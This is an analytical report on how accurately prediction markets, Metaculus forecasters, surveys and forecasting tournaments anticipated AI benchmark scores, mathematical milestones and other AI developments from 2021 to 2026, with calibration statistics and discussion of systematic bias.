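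Kalshi's contract on the best model of 2025 moved similarly. When it opened in November 2024, traders expected ChatGPT to win. xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, and then fell back. Gemini gained gradually and passed 91% only after Google released Gemini 3 in November. The probability traders gave to a Chinese model reaching first place rose above 40% after DeepSeek released R1, but had dropped to about 2% by late December. Traders reacted strongly to each release, and at least two of those reactions, to Grok 3 and R1, were too strong or too early.

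An unexpected winner can also be a company that the market does not list. Kalshi has a market on which company will lead the coding ranking of the benchmark site LiveBench on 31 December 2026. In late August, traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight gave it a median chance of 35%, slightly less than OpenAI's 36.7%. The panel put 9.5% on a company that Kalshi had not listed, and if such a company won, all nine contracts would pay nothing. 商傳媒 reported that one unlisted company, Abacus.AI, was already in fifth place. The prices of the nine contracts should therefore add up to less than a dollar, and a reader who rescales them to 100% will overstate every listed company's chances.

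## How well did crowds foresee the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025?

Reasoning models are language models that work through a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's research, describes this as extra training that lets the model make good use of a longer answer. OpenAI released an early version of its first such model, o1, in September 2024 and announced a much stronger one, o3, on 20 December.

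On some tests, o3 scored far above the earlier trend. François Chollet's ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% on it, Chollet wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2024), but o3 scored 75.7%. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The early version of o1 had shown no such improvement, scoring 1% in a preliminary test, the same as the older GPT-4o, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*.

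Forecasts made before 20 December 2024 therefore show whether crowds foresaw the jump, while later ones show how well they predicted what came next, which was easier.

The scores these crowds forecast are at least a year old, and many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, over two days of four and a half hours. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had put it at 16% or more. A reader set up a Manifold market on their disagreement, and it became the main market on the question, with about 2,900 traders.

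Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve yes if either of the two men accepted that an AI had succeeded. Under Christiano's rules, the system had to be built before the contest and earn gold within the students' time limits, counting only complete solutions. The system could write ordinary proofs or formal ones that a computer can check, and companies could grade their own results if the grading looked defensible.

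No full price history turned up, but traders' comments and saved pages give a rough one:

| Time | Price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% after one large bet | 0.18, then 0.36 |
| About a year before the contest | 69% | 0.10 |
| Early 2025, about five months before | 81% to 85% | 0.04 to 0.02 |
| Shortly before the contest | 40% to 45% | 0.36 to 0.30 |
| After OpenAI announced its result | 93% | 0.005 |

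Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved yes.

The crowd was right about this milestone much earlier than the two experts, but then changed its mind. The price rose steeply in July 2024, when Google DeepMind reported that its systems had reached silver-medal level, and rose again after o3. But just before the contest, it was back to about its 2022 level.

The market's price in early 2025 may have partly reflected a looser reading of the rules. One trader argued that a gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count if the model had never seen them. Christiano then ruled that only the 2025 contest counted (Manifold).

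A stricter market shows the same decline. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 problems and required a reliable report within a month of the contest. The saved copies are undated, but they can be ordered by the number of traders. The price was 77% with 52 traders, 69% with 142 and 52% with 216. In a later copy, one trader had placed a large order to buy Yes at 40%.

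Traders had good reason for doubt. In the spring of 2025, leading models scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps to select the American team. The olympiad requires complete proofs, but developers had trained the models mostly on problems with short answers. Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% soon afterwards, still far from gold. Many traders thought only a system built around formal proofs could win.

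On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental general-purpose model had scored 35 points out of 42 without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the result used recently developed techniques and had surprised many of the company's staff. Outside traders were unlikely to have known about these techniques a month earlier.

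Both systems also only just won gold, scoring exactly the required 35 points by solving five problems perfectly and failing to solve the sixth. More than 15% of the contestants solved the third problem, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. With a harder third problem, the same models might have missed gold, and a price of 45% would have looked sensible. The fall from 85% was a mistake in hindsight, but one contest isn't enough to show that 45% was the wrong probability.

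### One result, several answers

Other markets on "AI wins gold" had different criteria, so they did not resolve yes. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that some members of the public could already use, and it resolved no on 29 July.

On Polymarket, 929 traders bet about $1 million on a contract tied to two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize. The first required an open-source system released before the olympiad. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows Yes trading at 0.1 cents at least five months after two companies had reached gold level. Before the olympiad, a Manifold user was puzzled that real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another user guessed that the real-money markets required open-source AI, in which case both prices could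 have been reasonable.

A popular chart of how far expectations had moved has a similar problem. According to a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the median predicted year for an AI to win gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The post did not name its source. If the forecasts came from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the July 2025 result did not settle them. That question was still open after the contest, with 296 forecasters and an estimate of August 2026. Even so, the 2021 forecast was not a good one, since the median moved 14 years closer within a year.

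### How far off were the dates?

Metaculus also had questions about when AI would reach other milestones, and most of them had few forecasters. The middle half is the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the crowd's forecast.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median date | Middle half | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on ARC-AGI | 4 | 8 July 2026 | June 2025 to March 2028 | 20 December 2024 |
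| Gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics | 41 | 28 November 2025 | not recovered | 3 February 2025 |
| 75% on SWE-bench Verified | 11 | 2 August 2025 | March 2025 to May 2026 | 12 June 2025 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 21 September 2025 | March 2025 to July 2026 | not reached by the end of 2025 |

The worst miss was on ARC-AGI. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened in July 2024, and its median was more than 18 months too late. The answer came six months before the early end of the middle half of forecasts. But the question had only four forecasters, which is barely a crowd. Two undated copies of Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* show medians of February 2026, with six forecasters, and July 2025, with eleven. Both medians were also later than o3's result.

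The forecast for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, is better evidence because 41 people took part. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) asked for the date, and the median forecast was almost ten months too late.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, which human annotators have checked. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) was only seven weeks too late, while the median in Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was at least three months too early. The two medians imply that models would go from 75% to 90% in seven weeks. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how long the last, hardest problems would take.

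The seven-week error depends on which scores count. Metaculus resolved its question as if a model had reached 75% on 12 June 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which checks a well-known scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, puts the best score by mid-2025 at 74.5%. By that stricter count, the crowd's date may have been too early.

### Did o3 pass 85% on ARC-AGI?

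Metaculus's four-person question resolved on the day OpenAI announced o3, but other ARC-AGI markets depended on cost and on who could use the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* covered a leaderboard open to commercial models. After the o3 announcement, a trader argued that the market should resolve no because o3 had passed 85% only by exceeding the cost limit. Another had sold at a loss after reading the detailed rules too late. The surviving comments don't include a final ruling.

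The contest's grand prize had a stricter rule, which excluded closed commercial models such as o3. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* required a score of at least 85% on a private set of puzzles. Its price was 49%, apparently in the weeks before o3, and a related market stood at 9% at some point in 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reported that nobody claimed the grand prize that year, although the organisers had by then moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best contest entry scored 24%.

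Traders who gave the ARC prize a 50% chance of being won were too optimistic about small, open systems, while Metaculus's forecasters were too pessimistic about what a large company could do with an expensive model. A reader would have been misled by taking either number as a forecast of when AI would solve ARC.

### Scores at the end of 2025

Forecasters also predicted benchmark scores for the end of the year. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, an early forecast by five people was 79.8%, and a later copy of the question shows a forecast of 81.8%. Both were very close, but the later one may date from late in the year, when much of the answer was known.

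A group of ten at Harvard's AI Safety Student Team did much worse on the same Metaculus question in February 2025. Their median of 94.2% was too high, and they were very confident in it, with the middle half of their forecast running from 90.5% to 96.9%.

In an undated copy of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, traders gave a 59% chance to the correct range of scores (75% to 85%) and most of the remaining probability to higher scores. In a smaller Manifold market, *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, traders gave a 54% chance to scores between 85% and 95% and only 37% to the correct range. The surviving copies don't allow a comparison at fixed times before the deadline.

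Before reasoning models, progress on the original SWE-bench was easier to forecast. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), 25 forecasters gave a median forecast of 30.9% by the end of 2024, and the result was 29.4%. That median may have been recorded late in the forecasting period.

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had narrow answer ranges for low scores, such as 2% to 5%, but a single range for everything from 30% to 100%. After o3, traders put an 89% probability on that top range. They were right, but the market had become nearly useless because its answers didn't distinguish a score of 31% from one of 99%. Manifold opened a new version with better ranges.

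A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, accepted any credible report of a fully automated system scoring above 30%. Traders soon pointed to a reported 32% from o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The final figure of about 41% was also above the threshold. No dated prices are available for this market.

Traders did not expect scores to keep rising as sharply as they had with o3. Manifold showed a 3% chance of a score above 80% in 2025, again in an undated copy. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, with 293 forecasters, resolved no, but its past probabilities are not on record.

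### The AI Digest survey

The most complete set of forecasts came from a survey rather than a trading platform. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on social media or in a newsletter.

They were an unrepresentative group of forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, found that 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

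Five questions asked what the best score on a benchmark would be by the end of 2025. RE-Bench, made by the AI evaluator METR, has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, scored so that 0 matches the starting code's performance and 1 matches that of an expert's reference solution. Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

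| Benchmark | Score given at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of the five benchmarks and correctly showed large gains for all five. The ranges were also about as wide as they should have been, which is unusual when people forecast fast change. Between 127 and 149 people gave a usable range for each benchmark, but each benchmark had only one result, so the table contains five tests of calibration, not several hundred.

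Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The results are a little uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from partly different tests. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which was much closer to the forecast, and later corrected it to 72.6%.

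### How much of the accuracy came after o3?

OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 forecasters on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The timing of responses matters most for FrontierMath. Respondents who answered before o3 were predicting a year of progress from a score of 2%, while those who answered later started from 24%. Binksmith and colleagues noted that before 2025 began, o3 had already beaten the earlier group's median forecast for the end of that year.

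Epoch AI reported that the earlier group's median was about 30% below the result and the later group's about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, since a median 30% lower in relative terms would be about 28%, a score o3 had not yet reached. The earlier group therefore expected roughly 11%, and the later group roughly 51%. The combined median of 40% looks accurate because it falls between the medians of two groups that missed in opposite directions.

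The later group's starting point was also too high. The organisers estimated the 24% from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was 18.7%. Epoch AI also measured the final score, so some respondents were extrapolating from one test setup to another. Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

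The 71.7% score that OpenAI reported for o3 may have made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified worse. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because the model had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score at the end of 2024 was 62%, so anyone who started from o3's score would expect a higher result a year later. Other respondents overshot because they thought companies would train specifically for this popular test, or that scores would quickly approach the maximum.

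### Why did forecasters miss on Cybench?

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, the largest miss among the benchmarks. Epoch AI read the explanations a few dozen respondents had given and suggested two causes. Some respondents had relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because strong results on a hacking test would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

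A third cause was an outdated starting point. The survey gave the best score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%, which the organisers learned only later. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72%, halving the error.

Metaculus hosted copies of the survey's questions, and three forecasters there expected a score of 62.3% on Cybench, almost the same as the survey's forecast. They may have seen the same background material as the survey's respondents, so their forecast isn't independent evidence of how hard the result was to foresee.

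### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also covered AI's effects outside benchmarks. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Four more questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings. Under its safety framework, the company rated each kind of risk, before any safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical.

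| Risk | Rating needed for yes | Median probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High | 30% | Disputed | 0.49 if yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | None | not scored |

The first two questions resolved yes within about three months of the survey's close. OpenAI's research agent Deep Research reached the medium rating for cybersecurity, and o3-mini reached it for autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with one that left out persuasion.

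Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question on chemical and biological weapons could no longer have a clear answer, because the new framework tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI still counted it as a yes, reasoning that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition. Under that definition, a model qualified if it helped experts develop a new kind of threat or gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but they gave too little weight to the possibility that models would help people with basic training create known ones.

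With that question included, the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Without it, the average is 0.14.

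## Do crowds systematically underestimate AI progress?

A crowd systematically underestimates AI progress if progress is repeatedly faster than it forecast. A few famous misses can't establish this, because events correctly given a 10% chance still happen about one time in ten. The direction of the errors depends on the subject. Crowds have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, and the same is probably true of mathematical achievements. But they have also expected too many new developments by short deadlines, too many research papers and too much computing power.

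### How to test for bias

For a question about a number, the result's position in the crowd's forecast is the probability the crowd gave to that result or a lower one. If the crowd gave an 80% chance that the best score on a benchmark would be 70 or lower, and the score was 70, the position is 0.8. A position near 1 means the result was higher than almost anything the crowd expected. When a lower number means faster progress, as with error rates and dates, subtracting the position from 1 makes a high position mean surprisingly fast progress there too.

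If a crowd is well calibrated, positions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and they average 0.5. Their standard deviation is √(1/12), or about 0.289, so the average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.289 / √n. With 20 questions, the standard error is 0.065. An average of 0.65 would be 2.3 standard errors above 0.5, and luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

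An average of 0.5 doesn't prove that the forecasts were good, because a badly overconfident crowd will also average 0.5 if half the results fall well above its range and half well below. It therefore helps to check whether about half the results fell in the middle half of the forecast, as they should.

For yes-or-no questions, one can test for bias by comparing the sum of the crowd's probabilities with the number of questions that resolved yes. If the crowd gives ten questions a 30% chance each, three should resolve yes on average. The standard deviation of that number is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p), or about 1.4, so one yes or five would be weak evidence of bias.

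Because AI questions are rarely independent, the real uncertainty is larger than the standard errors below suggest.

### In 2021, the crowd expected too much

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, ran both tests on Metaculus's AI questions in July 2021. Dillon used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's duration, before the answer could become obvious.

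Of the resolved yes-or-no questions, 41 were about whether some development would happen by a certain date. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the medians had been the true probabilities, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. Dillon repeated the calculation with the more sceptical forecasts at the crowd's 25th percentile, which implied 13.7 developments and a 25% chance of 11 or fewer.

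The Brier score did not reflect this. The crowd scored 0.2027, almost the same as the 0.2032 expected from a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts. Forecasts near 50% get almost the same Brier score whichever way the question resolves, so a lean towards yes can leave the average unchanged.

Some of the developments failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. In some cases, nobody seemed to have tried the task. In another, a system had met the technical requirements, but its makers had not submitted the work to a journal, which the rules required. Forecasters may also overestimate how often anything happens by a deadline, since Manifold's early prices for yes were about 8 points too high across all topics.

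Progress was faster than the crowd forecast on eight of the 16 resolved numeric questions and slower on the other eight, so these questions show no bias in either direction. But only two results, both counts of research papers, fell in the middle half of the forecast. If the crowd were calibrated, about eight would be expected there, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. This is much stronger evidence that the crowd was overconfident than the yes-or-no questions provide that it was biased.

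Dillon called the evidence for bias weak. All the yes-or-no questions resolved within a year, half of them within 77 days, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. The tournament had 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction, the platform's weighted aggregate, as it stood when each question closed to new forecasts.

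Taking all 69 questions together, Prieto found no evidence of bias. But this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The averages below, calculated from the individual results, show the difference between subjects:

| What the questions were about | Questions | Average position | Standard error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
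| Computing power and hardware prices | 10 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The crowd underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of AI research papers. It may also have overestimated economic indicators such as the stock market value of technology companies, but Prieto found that this result was compatible with no bias.

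On 15 of the 32 benchmark questions, the result was in the top quarter of the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd were well calibrated, we would expect eight results there. The misses were often small in absolute terms. On COCO, a test of recognising objects in pictures, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4 and the best score was 58.7. That is a difference of only 1.3 points, but the middle half of the forecast was 0.3 points wide.

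The bias also depended on how far ahead the crowd was looking:

| Benchmark questions about | Questions | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 0.77 |
| January 2022 | 10 | 0.65 |
| February 2023 | 11 | 0.47 |

Most of these forecasts closed between early 2021 and the end of that spring, so the crowd was too cautious about the next few months and had no clear bias about the next two years. This pattern is only suggestive, because the groups are small and many of the same benchmarks appear in all three.

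Part of the reason is that some benchmarks stalled. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94 in both June 2021 and February 2023. The best score on WikiSQL, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, stayed at 87.8. Forecasters had expected both scores to rise. Language models improved greatly over that period, so researchers had probably stopped competing on these tests. Forecasters could therefore have overestimated these scores while underestimating AI progress overall.

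The evidence of bias in the computing forecasts is weaker than their average position of 0.24 suggests. The two worst misses were on questions about graphics card performance per dollar. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up card prices, and the median forecast for January 2022 was three times the actual figure. Without these two questions, the average rises to 0.30. Several of the other computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which, as Prieto notes, mostly run numerical simulations and do little AI work.

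The finding that forecasters overestimated the number of research papers looks more solid. They expected the rapid growth of earlier years to continue and predicted about 9,600 new papers on language processing in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100. However, a count over six months or a year may depend on conference deadlines as much as on the pace of the field.

### Was the tournament's low score a fair one?

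The average log score in the tournament was 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved number and date questions on Metaculus. A flat probability curve over the whole range would score 0. Prieto explained the score in terms of bits, or powers of two. On that reading, the crowd typically gave the right answer about 1.6 times the density that a flat curve would have, compared with 4.5 times for the wider set of Metaculus questions. Without the two questions on graphics cards, the tournament average would have been 0.93.

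Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus and co-wrote its study of AI questions, objected in the comments that the comparison was unfair. Many tournament questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. The answer to an ordinary question may be nearly known by the time the question closes. Mühlbacher suggested averaging the scores over time instead, but still expected the AI questions to look worse.

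Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat and had not checked how early other Metaculus questions closed. The data support Mühlbacher's description. All 69 questions closed at least four months before they resolved, and 32 closed more than a year before.

Within the tournament, though, forecasts did not score noticeably worse on questions that closed longer before they resolved. Prieto estimated the change in log score for each extra day between closing and resolution, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to +0.002. This does not rule out a sizeable effect, because at the lower end an extra year would lower the score by 0.73 points, half of the gap between the tournament and the rest of Metaculus.

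Mühlbacher questioned a second figure, that about 70% of the forecasts had beaten the flat curve. Even a perfect forecast can't do so every time. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will give 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 less probability than a flat forecast does. One of those totals comes up a third of the time, so this person would beat the flat forecast only 67% of the time. Prieto liked the example and replied that forecasts should be compared with a better baseline where one exists, but had assumed that a flat curve was the best available for these questions.

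The finding on bias doesn't depend on comparisons with other questions, so none of this affects it. Mühlbacher asked how likely the crowd was to underestimate progress on benchmarks again. Prieto was about 80% confident that it had done so up to then, but thought forecasters had probably learned from the experience.

Metaculus then opened a question on how much its Community Prediction would go on underestimating AI benchmark progress, and Mühlbacher invited users to forecast it on 8 August 2023. A forecast centred on 0.5 meant the user expected no bias, and a higher one meant they expected continued underestimation. The question would have been the cleanest test available, because Metaculus specified it before the results came in, but searches in December 2026 found no record of how it resolved.

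An earlier, smaller Metaculus project, from late 2019 and early 2020, recruited top forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged a log score of 1.77 on 11 numeric questions and, according to Prieto, showed no evidence of bias on these or on 23 yes-or-no questions.

### Two years of benchmark forecasts on Hypermind

Hypermind's forecasters made the most dramatic underestimate. In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

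For June 2022, the crowd predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a third benchmark, which tests video recognition, and somewhat slower on the fourth, which measures whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

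Hypermind's website may have made the misses look worse. It limited how wide a forecast could be, so very unsure forecasters could not fully express their uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's own 90% range without the limit. But Lifland was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

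Another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, faced no such limit. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already around their 75th percentile for 2026. Steinhardt also underestimated progress. In 2021, he found the Hypermind crowd's prediction of just over 50% by 2025 surprisingly high, but AI reached that score three years early.

Metaculus's July 2022 forecasts for June 2023, however, did well on both MATH and MMLU, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best scores that June were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had registered similar but slightly lower forecasts on the same day, and the results were at the 41st percentile of the MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of the MMLU forecast.

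Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU, even with an extra month of information. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly called this too low at the time, because combining two existing methods would have given about 74%.

So one crowd was well calibrated on these two benchmarks while another's forecasts were far too low on one of them, which shows that crowds don't necessarily make the same errors. A Hypermind participant thought that traders there knew less about AI, and suspected that the site's display of current scores had pulled uninformed forecasts down.

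### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters outside the public platforms made similar mistakes in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts on the risks in question and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong records. They forecast AI progress alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade each other when they disagreed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred:

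| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability of progress at least this fast, the outcomes fell on average at about the 90th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts and the 75th percentile of the experts'. Well-calibrated forecasts would average the 50th percentile, with a standard error of 14 percentile points for four questions. The superforecasters' result is therefore hard to explain by chance, but chance could explain the experts'. Both results are weaker evidence of underestimation than this calculation implies, because all four outcomes depended on the same improvements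 in language models.

The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

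### Did anyone expect AI to solve a famous problem?

By 2025, forecasters had mostly stopped underestimating benchmark scores, with Cybench the largest exception in Epoch AI's analysis. In 2026, AI again progressed faster than some careful forecasts predicted. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes one forecaster's predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. By the summer, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also looked too conservative, though that case turned out to be less clear than it first seemed.

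A much bigger surprise came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

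A year earlier, the median forecast on Metaculus was that somebody would solve the problem in December 2059. That is 33 years too late, but it came from only 21 forecasters. On a related question, 61 people forecast when the next of the Millennium Prize Problems would be solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these. Their median was September 2031, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to February 2036. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If Metaculus accepts it, the solution came two years before that range began.

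Forecasters on another question gave AI better chances, even under strict conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required an AI to settle a Millennium problem by itself and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, 14 forecasters gave this a 39% chance of happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2033. By November, there were 20 forecasters and the median had moved later, to June 2035, even though AI had won gold at the olympiad in between. New participants may explain the shift.

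Manifold's traders were also sceptical. In *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a market based on a Wikipedia list, they put the chance of success before 2027 at 13% in December 2025 and 29% by April 2026. If the Riemann proof or any other result counts, these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.76 and 0.50. The market had about two dozen traders, so a few enthusiasts could have produced the whole rise.

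In October 2025, prices in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* implied a 14% chance of a proof, whether by humans or AI. Collaboration between people and AI accounted for 8 percentage points of this, and AI working alone for 3. The market had only 20 traders and 363 mana of trading, so it barely counts as a crowd forecast.

Other low prices were right. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had 178 traders and stood at 1% in December 2025, shortly before its deadline passed. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3% in April 2026, and Anthropic found the first proof instead. Bets against an AI proof would have won every year before 2026.

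Some forecasts of slow progress may also prove correct under their questions' rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Questions that require publication in a journal may stay open for a long time. And because Alpöge worked with Claude, the proof may not count as the work of an AI "operating independently".

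No prices were found for the months just before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is unclear whether traders expected it. They had some warning, because Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where all of them must lie if the hypothesis is true. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

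### Why might crowds be too cautious?

One explanation is that forecasters stay too close to the current record. A record can only stand still or improve, so a narrow forecast centred on today's best score can only underestimate progress. The AI Progress Tournament fits this explanation well. On one image classification index, the early forecast was close to the eventual result, but forecasters lowered it as months went by without news. Staying close to the record would also explain why the bias was largest in forecasts looking a few months ahead. Forecasters looking two years ahead can't easily assume that nothing will change, and in the tournament they tended to expect improvement even on tests that stalled.

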